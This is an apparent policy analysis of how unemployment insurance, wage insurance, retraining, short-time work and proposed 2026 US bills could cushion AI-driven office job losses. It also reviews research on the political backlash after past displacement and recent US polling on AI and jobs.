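In 2020 and 2021, the US government at times added $300 to $600 a week to regular unemployment benefits, at a total cost of nearly half a trillion dollars. *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022) measured the effects using Chase customers' bank account data. Overwhelmed state offices paid some people much later than others who had lost their jobs at the same time, so the researchers could compare the two groups. They also compared unemployed people with similar employed people when the supplements started or stopped.

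Recipients of the pandemic unemployment supplements spent 27 to 42 cents of each extra dollar within a month. While the $600 supplement lasted, unemployed households spent more than they had before losing their jobs. The supplements account for over 20 percent of the recovery in total spending but only 5 percent of the shortfall in employment, so they did little to keep people from taking jobs. This was partly because many employers called their old workers back, which was particular to the pandemic. But Ganong and colleagues attribute about half of the unusually small effect on job-finding to the supplements being temporary and coming when jobs were scarce, conditions that would also hold in other recessions.

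The supplements raised the income replacement rate, and recipients' marginal propensity to consume (MPC) determined how much of that money they spent. People who had little savings years before the pandemic spent more of each dollar, even after the supplements had raised their bank balances. Office workers with savings would therefore probably spend a smaller share of such payments at first.

Regular unemployment benefits last 26 weeks in most states. *Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel, 2019) found that spending drops sharply when benefits run out, even though people know the date in advance. This is a minor problem if most people have found work by then. If AI displaced a million accountants within a few months and most of them had to change occupations, their spending could fall a second time when their benefits ran out half a year later.

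People who have never been hired usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, because eligibility depends on past earnings. A bill summary from Senator Bennet (2025) lists new entrants to the labor market and the self-employed among those the system leaves out. So far, AI seems to have reduced hiring more than it has caused layoffs, so unemployment insurance misses most of the people AI has affected.

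### What a $120,000 earner would receive in California

California pays most unemployment claimants about half of their weekly wage in their best-paid quarter, up to $450 a week, a maximum unchanged since 2005. Everyone who earned more than about $47,000 a year gets the same amount. Over 26 weeks, a worker who earned $120,000 a year loses $60,000 in pay and collects $11,700 in benefits, less than 20 percent of what she lost. Some other states have much higher maximums.

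The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a US Senate bill from October, would require states to replace 75 percent of pay in the best-paid quarter. States could still cap the benefit, but the cap would have to be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. If that average is $1,800 in California, as assumed in the table, the cap there would have to be at least $1,200.

| Weekly benefit | Worker on $40,000 | Worker on $120,000 |
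|---|---|---|
| California's formula | $385 (50% of pay) | $450 (19%) |
| With the $600 supplement of 2020 | $985 (128%) | $1,050 (45%) |
| Senate bill, lowest permitted maximum | $577 (75%) | $1,200 (52%) |

The pandemic supplements worked so well partly because they paid most recipients more than their old jobs had. The same flat amount would leave the $120,000 earner with less than half of her salary.

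Lower taxes offset more of her lost pay than unemployment insurance does. If she paid 30 percent of her salary in taxes, she now saves $692 a week. Together with the $450 benefit, that replaces 49 percent of her lost pay, ignoring tax on the benefit. In the original case in the section on past recessions, displaced workers make up half of their lost pay. That is about right for this worker for six months. After that she has only the tax saving, or 30 percent, unless she finds a job.

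### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Until 2022, the United States offered it under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Most participants received training and longer unemployment benefits. Those aged 50 or over could instead take wage insurance, which paid up to half the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years.

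*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses records on 76,500 workers to compare people just above and just below the age limit of 50. Disability benefits also become easier to get at that age, so the paper subtracts the difference between the same age groups among workers whose applications to the trade program had failed.

Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, though the difference disappeared after four years. Over those four years, they earned over $18,000 more than people slightly too young to qualify, who earned about $68,600 in total. The gain came mostly from finding work about three months sooner. Their new jobs paid no less than those of the younger group, and the government gained more from taxes and reduced benefit payments than it spent.

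Results from abroad are weaker. Trials in Canada and Germany found small or unclear effects, but few people took part, and the rules were stricter. Participants in Canada had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks.

The American program would have done little for office workers. It paid at most $10,000 over two years, and only to people whose new job paid $50,000 a year or less. A manager whose salary fell from $120,000 to $80,000 would have received nothing. If her salary had fallen to $45,000, the $10,000 would have replaced less than 7 percent of the pay she lost over two years.

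If the limits were raised, the program would probably no longer pay for itself, though that would not make it a bad idea. Without limits, the manager who now earns $80,000 would receive $20,000 a year, or $40,000 in total. If she found that job three months sooner, the government would gain perhaps $6,000 in taxes and save about $5,900 in California benefits.

Its success might not carry over to a large program either. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible, so their faster job searches hardly affected anyone else. If a million accountants searched harder for the same few openings, many would take jobs that others would have gotten.

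### Retraining

Retraining could raise pay for years, but it is slow, and students in full-time courses earn nothing. In the first year, it supports spending mainly through the benefits paid to students. Retraining also helps only if workers finish with skills that employers still want.

Workers just under 50 in the wage insurance study could get training and extended benefits, so the study also shows that offering wage insurance got people back to work faster than offering training alone. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), which covers earlier research on Virginia, found that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

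In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) calls the evidence on traditional government retraining mixed. Shorter programs that train people for particular employers and industries have raised incomes significantly, but they mostly help low-paid workers move up. A displaced lawyer would often retrain for a job that pays less than her old one, and would have to guess which jobs AI won't replace.

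Brault and colleagues' model suggested that retraining could help a great deal if it succeeded, but the evidence gives little reason to expect it to work for many office workers at once.

### Short-time work

Short-time work programs pay employees for part of the hours they lose when a firm cuts everyone's hours instead of laying people off. They are common in Europe. In April 2020, about 35 percent of French employees and 31 percent of Italian employees were in one, while the United States hardly used them.

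*Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2022) studies Italy's program during and after the Great Recession. Rules from the 1970s made some firms eligible and excluded others in the same narrow industry, and firms also needed more than 15 employees. In firms that used the program, hours per worker fell by 40 percent, and the number of employees was higher by a similar proportion than it would otherwise have been. Giupponi and Landais calculate that unemployment would have been almost 2 percentage points higher without the program.

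The benefits faded as Italy's slump continued. Firms in the least productive quarter were almost four times as likely to use the program as those in the most productive quarter. Three years later, workers who had stayed at unproductive firms through the program were doing no better than similar workers who had been laid off. Other firms in the same area grew more slowly because workers they could have hired stayed in jobs preserved by the program.

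Switzerland's short-time work program had better results. Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Short-Time Work and Unemployment in and after the Great Recession*, compared firms that local offices approved for the program with firms they rejected. Without it, the 7,857 workplaces that took part in 2009 would have laid off 20,600 more people. The program prevented those layoffs rather than just delaying them.

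Short-time work is poorly suited to the first round of AI displacement. A profitable insurer that no longer needs its claims staff has no reason to keep them on shorter hours. Italy's program also excludes managers and caps payments; the cap was €1,065 a month in 2009.

It fits the later rounds much better. A restaurant that loses its lunch customers after nearby offices close could keep its waiters on shorter hours, which would lower *f* directly. But this helps for long only if customers come back, and they may not if the district has permanently lost its office workers.

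### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic proposes different policies depending on how high unemployment rises.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that move staff to new roles |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, help for hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people who have run out of benefits or cannot find a first job |
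| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, possibly a basic income or public stakes in AI companies, with new taxes to pay for it |

Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for the last case. At around 10 percent unemployment, it would also support rules that slow displacement, provided they apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses business to its rivals. *The AI Layoff Trap* reaches the same conclusion about voluntary restraint. The condition is reasonable, but it means Anthropic need not slow down until a government requires every firm to do so.

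Longer unemployment benefits have the best evidence behind them, and Anthropic is right that they should start automatically. Its proposed wage insurance would need much higher limits to help office workers, but Anthropic proposes those limits only for the worst case. The investment accounts it proposes would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon, as Anthropic acknowledges.

The timing of the payments to young people is harder to defend. They would start only when unemployment reaches 10 percent, but companies are already hiring fewer young people while the rate is 4 percent. Anthropic also wants governments to watch labor force participation, wages and labor's share of income, but its main trigger is the unemployment rate, which can stay low when people leave the labor force.

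Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* reports that the company has pledged $350 million to work on solutions. Divided among 1.5 million displaced workers, that would be about $233 each. Private money on this scale can pay for research and trials but can't replace lost wages.

### Bills in Congress in late 2026

Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act is the most detailed proposal for automatic relief. It would raise unemployment benefits and let people collect them for 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026). It would also create an allowance for people not covered by regular unemployment insurance and "Transition Wages" for workers who retrain after AI displaces them (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*,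 2026).

The higher benefits would address the problem of the California cap, and the allowance could reach graduates who never found a first job. But the full 52 weeks would become available only when unemployment reached 8.5 percent, which is a high threshold. If unemployment started at 3.8 percent and rose by 2.3 points a year, the average pace in Anthropic's extreme scenario, that would take about two years. People laid off at the start would have used up their 26 weeks long before then. In the substantial scenario, unemployment would stay far below the threshold.

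Transition Wages would also require someone to decide who lost a job because of AI. Trade Adjustment Assistance had a similar problem identifying jobs lost to trade. Its investigators could demand confidential company records but still needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. They approved only about 61 percent of petitions. AI's role would often be harder to establish, especially when a company has several reasons to cut staff. Benefits that depend only on losing a job avoid this problem.

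A House bill would tax large AI companies at rates that rise with unemployment and spend the money on jobs in construction, child care and elder care. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports starting rates of 2 percent on the value of tokens (the units of text that AI models process) or 3 percent on revenue, whichever raises more. Because the tax would make AI more expensive in a slump, it could weaken the loop in which slumps lead to more automation. It could also reduce the incentive to over-automate found in models of competing firms. At the starting rates, however, the tax would hardly matter to a company replacing a $100,000 salary with $20,000 of AI services, and it would raise only $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI revenue.

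Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would create a fund for workers, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI, according to his announcement, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). The bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act would track AI layoffs and study rapid retraining but would not pay displaced workers. Many recent bills focus on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), although the evidence for cash benefits is stronger.

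Wyden's bill had only Democratic sponsors at a time when Democrats were in the minority. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

### Whether ordinary tools would be enough

The pandemic is the best argument that relief programs would slow the loop. In the original case from the section on past recessions, 10 million displaced workers cut their spending by $250 billion a year. If people spent half of the relief they received, offsetting that cut would take $500 billion of payments, roughly what the pandemic unemployment supplements cost. Congress has thus run a program of the necessary size before, and that program raised spending quickly without keeping many people from working. Interest rates in late 2026 were also far enough above zero for the Fed to cut them, if inflation allowed.

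The counterargument is that these programs assume the old jobs, or similar ones, will return. Unemployment benefits usually last six months and American wage insurance lasted two years, but Davis and von Wachter measured earnings losses over 20 years. In Italy, short-time work stopped helping workers at the weakest firms when the slump persisted. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping displacement would require other policies as well. The $500 billion would also be due every year, and governments might not be able to keep paying it.

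Both arguments can be right, because supporting demand is easier than restoring careers. Regular payments could keep displaced workers, such as accountants, spending enough to protect the jobs of waiters and builders, even if the accountants never worked in accounting again. For the first year or two, the main risk is probably that Congress acts late or sends flat payments that replace little of a high salary.

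Relief that arrives late also does little to ease workers' fear of losing their jobs. An employee who knows she would get $450 a week in unemployment benefits has good reason to start saving before she loses her job. Promising higher benefits in advance should make her less cautious, but perhaps not by much. In the pandemic data, unemployed households did not adjust their spending before their benefits changed, even when the government had announced the dates.

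## Political change after earlier layoffs and financial crises

Voters who lose their jobs and wait months for help may turn against the government. No country has yet had mass layoffs from AI, so the evidence comes from banking crises, industrial robots, Chinese imports and the threshing machines of the early nineteenth century. Voting or unrest changed after each of these, but showing that job losses caused the change is harder, and predicting which policies people will demand is harder still.

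### Elections after banking crises

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, studied 827 national elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. They compared recessions that involved a banking crisis to ordinary recessions and to very deep recessions without one. In the five years after a banking crisis, the far-right vote rose by about 30 percent on average, which would take a party from 6 percent of the vote to about 8 percent. The far left made no comparable gains.

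| Approximate change after three years, 1950–2014 | Banking crisis | Ordinary recession | Very deep recession, no banking crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-right vote | +27% | +10% | +6% (very uncertain) |
| Vote for governing parties | −7% | almost none | +9% |
| Street protests, compared with trend | +14% | almost none | +6% (very uncertain) |

Funke and colleagues conclude that banking crises affect politics differently from other recessions. The difference is clear for governing parties, which voters rallied behind in other deep recessions, but less clear for the far right. Five years on, the far-right vote was 36 percent higher after a banking crisis and 29 percent higher after a very deep recession without one. The 29 percent estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or more than 36 percent. Between the world wars, ordinary recessions also raised the far-right vote,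 by about 22 percent.

They suggest that voters excuse a slump caused by a war or an oil shock but blame a banking crisis on policy failures, and that bailouts make people angrier. They do not test either explanation. If they are right, an AI slump could have worse political effects than its depth alone would imply, because particular companies would have chosen to replace their workers. A government rescue of lenders or AI companies would then add to the anger.

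Governing also became harder. After banking crises since 1950, governing parties' share of the vote was 4.4 percentage points below normal, and parliaments had about one extra party. In the United States, where new parties rarely win seats, the pressure would probably appear inside the two existing parties. Most of these effects disappeared within ten years, but a country would most need to pass relief in the first five.

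### Robots and the 2016 US election

Regions with many robots differ from other regions in many ways, so a simple comparison of how they vote proves little. Researchers instead combine national figures on robots in each industry with the mix of jobs in each place:

exposure = sum over industries of (local share of jobs) × (robots added nationally per 1,000 workers).

If 20 percent of a county's workers build cars, and carmakers add 4 robots per 1,000 workers while other industries add none, the county's exposure is 0.8 robots per 1,000 workers. This measure does not depend on whether a local factory bought robots because it was already in trouble.

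Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, applied this exposure measure to 3,108 US counties. They tested whether Donald Trump's 2016 gain over Mitt Romney's 2012 share of the two-party vote was larger in more exposed counties. Before adjustments, each additional unit of exposure was associated with a gain 2.0 percentage points larger. The figure fell to 0.5 points when they compared only counties in the same state and accounted for differences such as education, race, manufacturing jobs and Chinese imports.

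Their preferred estimate, 1.3 points, uses each area's mix of jobs in 1980, which recent local events cannot have influenced. They use it to calculate that if robot exposure had hardly grown from 2011 to 2015, Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and (barely) Pennsylvania, and Hillary Clinton would have won the election.

That conclusion is fragile. With the 0.5 estimate, the same calculation moves only Michigan to Clinton, and Trump still wins. Using the 1980 job mix also does not rule out other influences on voters that are tied to the same industries. An area that depended on carmaking in 1980 probably still did in 2016, and its voters may have liked Trump's promises about factory jobs regardless of how many robots local factories had installed.

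A second check used robot adoption in ten European countries, which American politics could hardly have affected. With all the adjustments included, the estimate was 6.8 points, with a margin of error of nearly 12, which is too imprecise to confirm or rule out an effect. The study is decent evidence that robot adoption moved some votes toward Trump, but weak evidence that it decided the election.

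### Robots and the radical right in Europe

In *We Were The Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied 14 western European countries from 1993 to 2016. To isolate the effect of robots, they predicted each country's robot adoption from the pace of adoption in other countries. Districts more exposed to robots shifted toward nationalist and radical-right parties.

They also measured individuals' exposure by estimating how likely each person would once have been to work in a job that robots can do, based on their age, sex, education and older employment patterns in the region. A young man who would have joined a car factory in the 1980s counts as exposed even if no factory ever hired him. That makes the measure useful for thinking about AI, whose main effect so far seems to be on hiring.

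A later version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), covers 13 countries. According to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. This difference is large compared with average support in the sample, which was only about 5 percent.

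The individual measure has its own weakness, because age, sex and education may affect voting for reasons unrelated to robots. The result is convincing only if the method separates those general differences from the effects of local job patterns and the pace of robot adoption. The result still holds after adjustments for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalization. Some of those attitudes may result from automation, in which case adjusting for them removes part of automation's real effect.

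Worldwide trouble in an industry could also bias the estimates from both European designs. If carmakers everywhere bought robots and moved work to cheaper countries, robot adoption abroad would predict both changes.

### Import competition and a divided response

Chinese imports caused a similar loss of factory work in particular American districts. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues examined elections from 2000 to 2016. They used only the part of the increase in imports that they could attribute to China and not to local conditions. They found "strong though not definitive evidence" of a political realignment that began before the 2016 election.

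In congressional elections, white-majority districts that were more exposed to imports became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while exposed districts with a minority-group majority became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Moderate Democrats lost in both kinds of district. In presidential elections, Autor and colleagues found that counties more exposed to imports shifted toward the Republican. The same kind of job loss can therefore push voters in opposite directions, so there is little reason to assume that AI layoffs would benefit one party everywhere.

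### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The clearest case of unrest over a technology is the "Captain Swing" riots, which laborers in Kent began in August 1830 and which grew to more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Threshing, which separates grain from husks, had provided up to half of an English farm laborer's winter income. Threshing machines then raised output per worker at least fivefold. Rioters attacked 514 of these machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

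In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate machines, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of the others. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so they also used soil to predict where machines would spread. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with heavier soil had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, whereas soil had made no clear difference to unrest in earlier decades.

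The soil method implies about 6.5 extra riots for each recorded machine, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. Much of this gap probably comes from missing records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements mentioned machines in only 36 of them. If the records included only one machine in nine everywhere, the estimate would be about 0.7 riots per actual machine. The method would also fail if wheat districts had some other grievance that appeared only in 1830, possibly because of that year's poor harvest.

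In parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where displaced workers could more easily find other work, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in remote ones. The link was stronger where landowners had fenced off common land on which poor families had kept a cow. These comparisons do not use the soil method, so they are more tentative, but they fit the economic evidence that displacement does most harm when people cannot find other work.

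Caprettini and Voth warn that threshing machines were an unusually severe case. The machines quickly displaced a large part of the workforce and created no new skilled jobs, since women and boys could run them. Most later technologies displaced fewer people more gradually. AI would resemble threshing machines only in the faster scenarios.

### How much of the populist vote job losses explain

In *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered*, Margalit (2019) argues that economic insecurity explains only a modest share of support for populist parties. People's worries about immigration depend little on whether they think immigrants affect their own finances. Causation can also run the other way, when people who dislike social change become gloomier about the economy and vote for populists.

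In a separate column, Margalit distinguishes between explaining the populist vote and tipping an election. The robot study illustrates the difference. Average exposure was 0.82, so the preferred estimate gives Trump about 1.1 extra percentage points in a typical county. He won nearly half of the two-party vote, so robots would account for roughly one in 45 of his votes, but 1.1 points is more than his margin in any of the three states.

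That doesn't settle how important economic causes are. A comparison between counties misses any effect on the whole country, such as general anger about the economy, and a lost job may take years to change someone's politics. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Countering right-wing populism* (2025) still described the causes as deeply disputed. For AI, Margalit's argument is a good reason not to expect job losses alone to create a mass movement, but a much smaller shift in votes can decide a close election.

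### What people wanted after losing out

Anelli and colleagues cite two studies in which workers at risk from automation were more likely to want the government to reduce inequality. But in Anelli and colleagues' own data, left parties, which usually promise this, gained no votes from automation, and mainstream left parties may have lost some. Perhaps voters no longer believed the promises, because budgets were tight and the main parties had come to offer similar welfare policies.

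Experiments by the economists Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik found that people prefer trade barriers as a response to job losses, even when technology caused them. Immigrants can also become targets. In another experiment, people choosing whom to lay off picked more immigrants when the company was automating than when it was restructuring.

Demands to restrict the technology itself are less common in elections, even though many people blame technology for job losses. Frey and colleagues report that in a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work but able to work, 35 percent gave technology as a reason and 32 percent gave jobs moving overseas. In 2017, 58 percent of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs companies could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper. But Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016. Some nationalist parties in Europe have proposed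 taxing companies that use robots, but as part of a broader promise to protect national workers.

So angry voters often blame what politicians tell them to blame. AI may be easier to blame than factory robots, because companies such as Block mention it when they announce layoffs, but a candidate would still have to make it an issue.

### Whether displaced office workers would react differently

None of these studies covers a large loss of office jobs. The Europeans most exposed to robots felt less able to influence politics. Professionals would probably be heard sooner, because they usually vote more often, know how to lobby, and can reach journalists.

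They are also better organized in some occupations. Unions once connected factory workers to left-wing parties, and *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025) found that union membership fell in western European regions with more exposure to robots. In an interview with PsyPost, Stanig said he suspects that this decline partly explains why the reaction took a right-wing form. Lawyers and doctors have professional bodies with influence over who may practice. They could ask for a rule that only a licensed person may sign a contract review or a diagnosis, a much narrower demand than a general limit on AI. Programmers and marketing managers mostly have no such body, so the best-protected professions could get rules that don't help anyone else.

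Educated voters may also choose different parties than factory workers did. Support for Trump was lower in areas with more graduates, and many European professionals vote for the left because of its social values. Laid-off office workers might therefore ask for redistribution or public control of AI companies more often than factory workers asked for similar measures. But those are the preferences of people with secure jobs, and their preferences could change if they lost those jobs.

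The handloom weavers of the early nineteenth century are a partial precedent. They had valued skills and earned more than farm laborers until power looms reduced many of them to bare subsistence. Workers petitioned Parliament against the new machines, and in the Luddite uprising of 1811 to 1813, textile workers smashed them. The government sent 12,000 troops in response. Unlike today's office workers, ordinary workers then could not vote, and Frey and colleagues ask whether the Industrial Revolution could have happened if they had been able to.

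Displaced workers' votes alone might still not swing an election. Suppose AI displaces 1.5 million people, spread across the states by population, and one in ten switches parties. About 13,000 of the switchers would live in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so together they would shift it by about 26,000 votes, a third of Trump's combined margin of 77,744 in those states in 2016. With 10 million displaced workers, the shift would be more than twice that margin. As with spending, the reaction of people who still have jobs could matter more than that of displaced workers.

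### From unrest to rules on technology

Votes and riots show that people are unhappy, but passing a law also requires legislators who can agree on it and officials who understand the technology. Banking crises fragmented parliaments, which made agreement harder. None of the studies measured whether governments regulated technology better or worse afterward.

Governments have responded to anger about machines in different ways. Before the Industrial Revolution, rulers often banned labor-saving inventions because they feared unrest. Britain then supported mechanization, partly to protect its position in trade. After the Swing riots, a special commission passed 252 death sentences, although Caprettini and Voth also write that the riots ushered in a period of institutional reform.

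An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where people had rioted. The published abstract omits this result, so it deserves some caution. If it is correct, the rioters restrained technology through fear rather than law. Similar anger at AI companies could slow the use of AI in offices without making the most capable systems safer.

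## Polls and survey experiments on AI and jobs

Most Americans already want stricter rules for AI, although AI has not yet caused mass layoffs. Heavy job losses might therefore add few new supporters of such rules, and would be more likely to change which rules people want and how much they care about getting them.

### American opinion in late 2026

In late September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 US adults. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose "too fast".

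The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 adults in the same week for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and gave them four options for what US AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six percent said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent said they should not.

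Quinnipiac also asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Some 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the combined 73 percent to mean that most Americans believe this risk exists. Most may believe that, but people can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen and still think it very unlikely. When ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked 2,545 adults in October how great various risks were, only 33 percent called human extinction a high risk, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

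Roser, writing for Our World in Data, compared five surveys of randomly selected people. In every one, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the margin depended on the answer options. The Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did. Another 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. In the ABC News poll, where nearly everyone took a side, 57 percent said AI was bad for society and 42 percent said it was good.

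According to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026), the share of people more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The share held steady even as white-collar employment fell further and further below its old trend.

Fears about jobs, however, kept growing. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reported that the share who feared AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 percent. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had improved for two years but cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

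Pessimism about AI and jobs extends beyond the United States. In a Pew survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Concern about AI was especially widespread in rich countries.

### How job losses rank among the worries

| Share who see a "high risk" of this as AI grows | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
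|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Majority | Majority |
| Many jobs disappearing | 65% | Majority | Majority |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 55% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% |

In these ABC News figures, job losses rank second and worry both parties. But Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to expect greater inequality, so a shared fear of layoffs may not lead both to support taxing AI companies and giving the money to workers.

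The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effects on 13 areas over the next ten years. For jobs, 58 percent of respondents expected a negative effect and 12 percent a positive one. Only privacy and children's safety online had worse results. This ranking is approximate because the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines a survey from February and March with one from June and July.

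Polls differ on whether people worry more about AI's effect on energy or on jobs. Respondents to the Annenberg survey were much less pessimistic about household utility costs than about jobs, with 38 percent expecting a negative effect on utility costs and 14 percent a positive one. But RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that when Politico asked for people's single biggest concern, 29 percent named higher electricity costs, 24 percent named blackouts and 21 percent named job losses. A person can expect AI to destroy many jobs and still worry more about her electricity bill, particularly if she thinks her own job is safe.

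Many people also seem to expect job losses without a slump. In the Annenberg survey, 38 percent expected AI to harm the economy, 20 points fewer than expected it to harm employment. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a similar gap in an April Fox News poll of voters. By 56 to 21 percent, voters said AI hurt job creation, but the margin was narrower for the national economy, at 42 to 27 percent.

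### Who fears for their own job

Among employed people, 41 percent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026 that they were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The figure was 50 percent for Democrats and 32 percent for Republicans. The published results also break down both this worry and support for regulation by age, though the figures for worry cover only people who work.

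| Age | Worried about own job or hours | Say government has done too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 70% |
| 30–49 | 48% | 57% |
| 50–64 | 40% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 31% (few work) | 73% |

People aged 30 to 49 were the age group most worried about their own jobs but the least likely to want more regulation. People of retirement age, most of whom have no job to lose, were the most likely. By summer, support among those aged 30 to 49 had risen to 64 percent, still the lowest of the four groups. This suggests that most of the current support for AI rules comes from something other than fear for one's own job. It doesn't prove that fear makes people oppose rules, because people in their thirties and forties also use AI more, and the worried people within that age group may well be the ones who want regulation.

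The payroll data showed harm to workers in their early twenties, but people aged 30 to 49 are more worried, and demand would fall more if they cut their spending.

Ordinary polls can measure fear of displacement, but they include too few displaced workers to measure those workers' views reliably. If 60 percent of Quinnipiac's 1,202 respondents work and 3 percent of those have lost a job to AI, the poll includes about 22 displaced workers. The margin of error for that group would be around 21 percentage points. To measure their views, a survey would have to recruit displaced workers specifically and, ideally, interview them before and after they lost their jobs.

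### Experiments that warn people about automation

Polls also can't show whether job fears cause support for regulation, because distrust of technology companies may cause both. An experiment can test this by giving a randomly chosen group information about job losses and comparing its answers with those of the other participants.

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three survey experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines*, a paper that predates the recent boom in news about AI, hiring and layoffs. Zhang told American workers how automation had affected jobs and how it might affect them in the future. The workers became more convinced that automation threatened American jobs, but they did not change their views on welfare, immigration and trade or become more willing to support programs that would prepare workers for new technology.

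In a later experiment, Anil Menon and Zhang told different groups of Americans that AI capable of transforming work was expected by 2026, 2030 or 2060. An earlier date made people somewhat more anxious about losing jobs but hardly changed their support for retraining or a basic income.

Both results count against the idea that news of AI layoffs will quickly build a majority for redistribution. They are weaker evidence about safety rules, which the experiments were not mainly about. Because 86 percent of Americans already favor independent standards, any further increase would also be hard to detect in an experiment. Such experiments usually record opinions minutes after people read a short text, so they can't show how long any effect lasts. Reading about layoffs is also very different from seeing half of your department laid off.

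People do respond to a specific personal cost. In the Politico poll, 37 percent supported a new data center in their area and 28 percent opposed it. Support dropped to 23 percent if it would raise their energy bill by $5 a month, and to 12 percent if the increase were $50. Respondents may have exaggerated how much they would mind paying $5. Still, the drop suggests that a specific bill affects people's views more than a forecast about the labor market does. A layoff costs far more than $50 a month, so actual job losses may also affect their views.

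### AI in the midterm elections

Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that many candidates from both parties ran against AI's expansion before the November 2026 elections for Congress. It attributes this to data centers as well as to fears of job losses. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 72 percent opposed a new data center in their community, up from 65 percent in March.

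Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. But a question about AI alone doesn't require voters to weigh guardrails against other issues. In an election, a Republican who wants guardrails may have to choose between a Democrat who promises them and a Republican who agrees with her on everything else.

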